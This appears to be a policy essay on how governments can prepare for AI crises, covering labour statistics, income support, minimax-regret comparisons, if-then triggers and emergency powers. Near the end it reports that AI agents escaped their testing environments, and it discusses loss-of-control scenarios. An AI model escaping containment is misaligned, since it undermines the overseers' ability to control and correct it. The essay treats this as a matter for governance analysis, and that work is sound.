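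The results were very different under the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Getting institutions moving passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use passed in 32%. Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario, but it rarely ends a crisis. A government that bought only what was useful in most scenarios could be well organised but unable to stop the crisis it faced.

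In the pilot, the gap between what scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%). It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing health and security agencies can do some of the work. These figures come from very few raters, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

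The method's ratings don't include what a capability costs if no crisis comes, which matters to anyone who expects slow progress. The method calls a capability "no-regret" if it helps in many crises without doing much harm, but every scenario in the library is a crisis. Only about 14% of the scenarios fit Slow Burn, the mildest of the British government's five futures for 2030. Planners still have to check the cost in a slow future separately.

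Two of the recommendations pass that check easily because they need little money. Governments can name a lead body for each type of AI crisis, and check whether officials already have working contacts at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. In the 2008 financial crisis and in Covid-19, people built many such working contacts during the crisis. Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular drills and a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. Britain's pandemic rehearsal showed that drills can be a waste if nobody has to fix the problems they reveal, so each drill needs someone named to make the fixes, and a deadline.

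### Jobs and incomes

Governments have to start collecting labour statistics early because nobody can measure a change without figures from before it. An overall unemployment rate may hide a collapse in the hiring of junior staff, so governments need to know which jobs firms are filling, at what level, and which tasks they have given to AI. These figures will be useful whichever forecast is right, since they will also show if jobs are changing slowly, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

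Income support is different because the government can build the system now and pay most of the cost only if people need it. A million claimants at £200 a week would cost £10.4 billion a year, but with no extra claimants the government would pay only to maintain the system.

Covid-19 showed how much government aid depends on existing administrative systems. In March 2020 the British government promised to pay most of the wages of employees whose work had stopped, and it began taking claims a month later. It could do this because employers already reported each worker's pay to the tax authority. In the United States, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefit, partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work.

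A scheme for AI would need a different design from the British one, which kept people attached to jobs that were likely to return after the lockdowns. If AI takes over a job permanently, paying the worker to wait for that job only delays their search for another. A government could prepare both temporary wage support and longer help with retraining, then choose between them when the data show whether the job losses are temporary or permanent.

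The payments can also start automatically. Since 1970, American law has provided extra weeks of unemployment benefit in states where unemployment passes a set level. That avoids a long argument in the middle of a recession, though a measure of total unemployment would miss job losses confined to a few occupations. All of this deals with uncertainty about how fast AI might change work. It wouldn't help against a pandemic or an AI system that people couldn't control.

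### When building capacity is not enough

These measures mostly build capacity. A government could also restrict AI development, for instance by limiting how powerful a model companies may train. Such choices can be compared without probabilities using minimax regret, the rule that Rennels and colleagues applied to emissions. A policy's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best policy for that future, and the rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

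The losses in the table are invented, with regrets in brackets.

| Policy | Slow future | Middling future | Dangerous future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 20 (14) | 100 (50) | 50 |
| Build capacity | 1 (1) | 6 (0) | 60 (10) | 10 |
| Restrict development | 15 (15) | 12 (6) | 50 (0) | 15 |

Building capacity ranks best because its loss is never more than 10 greater than that of the best alternative. It still loses 60 in the dangerous future. A small regret means only that no other option on the list would have done much better, which may not comfort the people living through that future. A government that cared only about the worst possible loss would restrict development instead, because the most it could lose is then 50 rather than 60.

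The result changes if restriction works better. Call its loss in the dangerous future *x*. The regret from building capacity there is 60 − *x*, while the largest regret from restriction stays at 15, its cost in the slow future. Restriction therefore wins when

60 − *x* > 15, or *x* < 45.

So low-regret measures are not enough if they leave most of a disaster in place and a measure with greater drawbacks would prevent a good deal of it. People who favour a slowdown believe *x* is small, while those who think companies would evade the limits, or that other countries would race ahead, believe it is close to 60 or higher. They disagree about the value of *x*, which the calculation can't settle.

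Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody using the rule would choose can change which of the others wins. Suppose someone adds a worldwide halt that would lose 40 in the slow future, 30 in the middling one and 40 in the dangerous one. Its largest regret is 40, higher than that of either building capacity or restriction. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the dangerous future to 40, which raises the largest regret from building capacity to 20. Restriction's stays at 15, so restriction now beats capacity. A lobbyist could exploit this by choosing what goes on the list, so officials should check whether the same option still wins when they add or remove others.

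Even rough probabilities help here. With the original losses, restriction has the lower average loss only if the dangerous future is more than 50% likely, assuming the slow and middling futures are equally likely. If restriction cut the loss in the dangerous future to 30, the threshold would fall to 25%. Two people who put the chance of that future at 5% and 80% would then disagree about restriction, but both would prefer building capacity to doing nothing.

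A government doesn't have to choose once and for all. It can build capacity now and restrict development later if the danger becomes clear. Suppose restriction would cut the dangerous loss to 30, and the government recognises the danger in time with probability *t*. Its average loss in that future is

30*t* + 60(1 − *t*) = 60 − 30*t*,

so its regret is 30 − 30*t*. That is below restriction's 15 if *t* is more than one half. Ignoring false alarms, and assuming that a late restriction works as well as an early one, waiting for a signal is better if the signal has more than an even chance of arriving in time.

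### If-then commitments

A trigger is an observation that people agree in advance will start the next, stronger measure. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to add a certain protection or stop if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, which serves as the trigger. Several AI companies have voluntarily adopted such commitments. This approach avoids arguments about dates. London's flood planners did much the same when they fixed the height of each wall without fixing the year for raising it.

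The planners could measure the sea, but there is no equivalent measurement for AI. A government could act on what models can do in tests, on accidents and near misses, or on actual damage. Test results come earliest but are the easiest to dispute. Damage is hard to deny, but it comes last and may be permanent. Accidents and near misses fall in between, as long as companies report them.

Mengesha and colleagues find that companies have published very different thresholds, and that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. A company that judges its own model has an obvious incentive to decide that it hasn't. Competition makes this worse. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, any slowdown depends on whether rivals take verifiable measures. That is understandable for a single company, but if every company did the same, each could wait for the others.

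Governments could do the checking, provided they have the staff. It would be safer to have independent testers report whether a threshold has been crossed and an elected official decide how to respond. The official should have to act, or publish a reason for not acting, by a fixed date. Otherwise the official could delay indefinitely by saying the result is still being studied.

Even honest testers will raise false alarms. Suppose one new model in 20 has a dangerous ability, and a test detects 90% of those models but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The chance that a flagged model is really dangerous is

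(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

The more disruptive a response to an alarm is, the stronger the evidence it needs. About two alarms in three are false, so if each one halted a company for a year, officials would soon start ignoring them. If an alarm instead led to a second test and a few weeks' delay, a false one would do little harm, and the government could save drastic measures for models that failed both tests.

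The trigger also has to leave enough time to prepare. If downloadable models trail the best model by about five months, a trigger that fires when the best model gains a hacking ability gives hospitals about five months. That is enough time to improve passwords and backups but not to replace an old records system, so longer projects like that have to start before the trigger fires.

The institute's December result shows the method partly working. On the day the result appeared, the NCSC's blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. But the post was only advice, and nobody had agreed beforehand who would pay for the weakest organisations to follow it.

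### Warnings that come late or persuade nobody

People who won't act on test results sometimes expect minds to change after a disaster that is bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. Relying on this is risky because such a disaster might not happen before the real catastrophe, or it might leave governments too busy with the damage to deal with the cause.

They might also disagree about the cause. Scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from, and showing that a chatbot had helped someone make a pathogen would be even harder. If harm grows gradually, there may be no single moment when a response is clearly needed. Whitehouse already describes the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 as "the new normal".

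People can agree on what caused an incident and still disagree about how to respond. According to the OECD article, agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google recently escaped their testing environments, which added to the argument about whether to slow AI down. One person can take the escapes as evidence that companies are losing control, and another as evidence that testing finds problems early. After a large cyberattack, a government might restrict AI or buy more of it for defence, and either could be reasonable.

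To make the best use of warnings, officials and companies could write down beforehand which events would lead them to change course, and prepare the measures they would then use. They should also write down how long they would continue without a warning, because the absence of warnings may mean only that nobody has detected the problem.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Strong triggers require strong powers, such as the power to shut down a data centre or seize a model. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of such powers. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it comes before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Emergency powers over AI could do all three. They also fear that governments would keep these powers and extend them to the next technology. Terrorists' use of dynamite, for example, helped bring about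 the expansion of government surveillance in the United States.

The objection is especially strong for AI, because one of the dangers is that a small group uses it to take power. A president who can switch off a rogue model can also switch off a model that opponents or journalists rely on. The more the public fears AI, the easier it would be to use a false alarm as a pretext.

Having no suitable powers is also risky, because a frightened government will probably stretch whatever law it has. The Biden administration based its proposed reporting rule for AI companies on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence. Some conservatives objected to this, and the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it. A narrow law that Congress had debated in advance would have been harder to abuse and to discard.

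Such a law could let the government halt a particular system for 30 days, based on published evidence from independent testers. A court could review the order immediately, and the legislature would have to approve any extension. Because these checks take time, a government could require much stronger evidence for longer halts but allow itself a very short one without prior approval, since a company can recover from losing a few days. The checks work only if courts and legislators are willing to use them, so a country where these institutions are weak has more reason to rely on backups, vaccines and secure hospitals, which don't give anyone the power to silence others.
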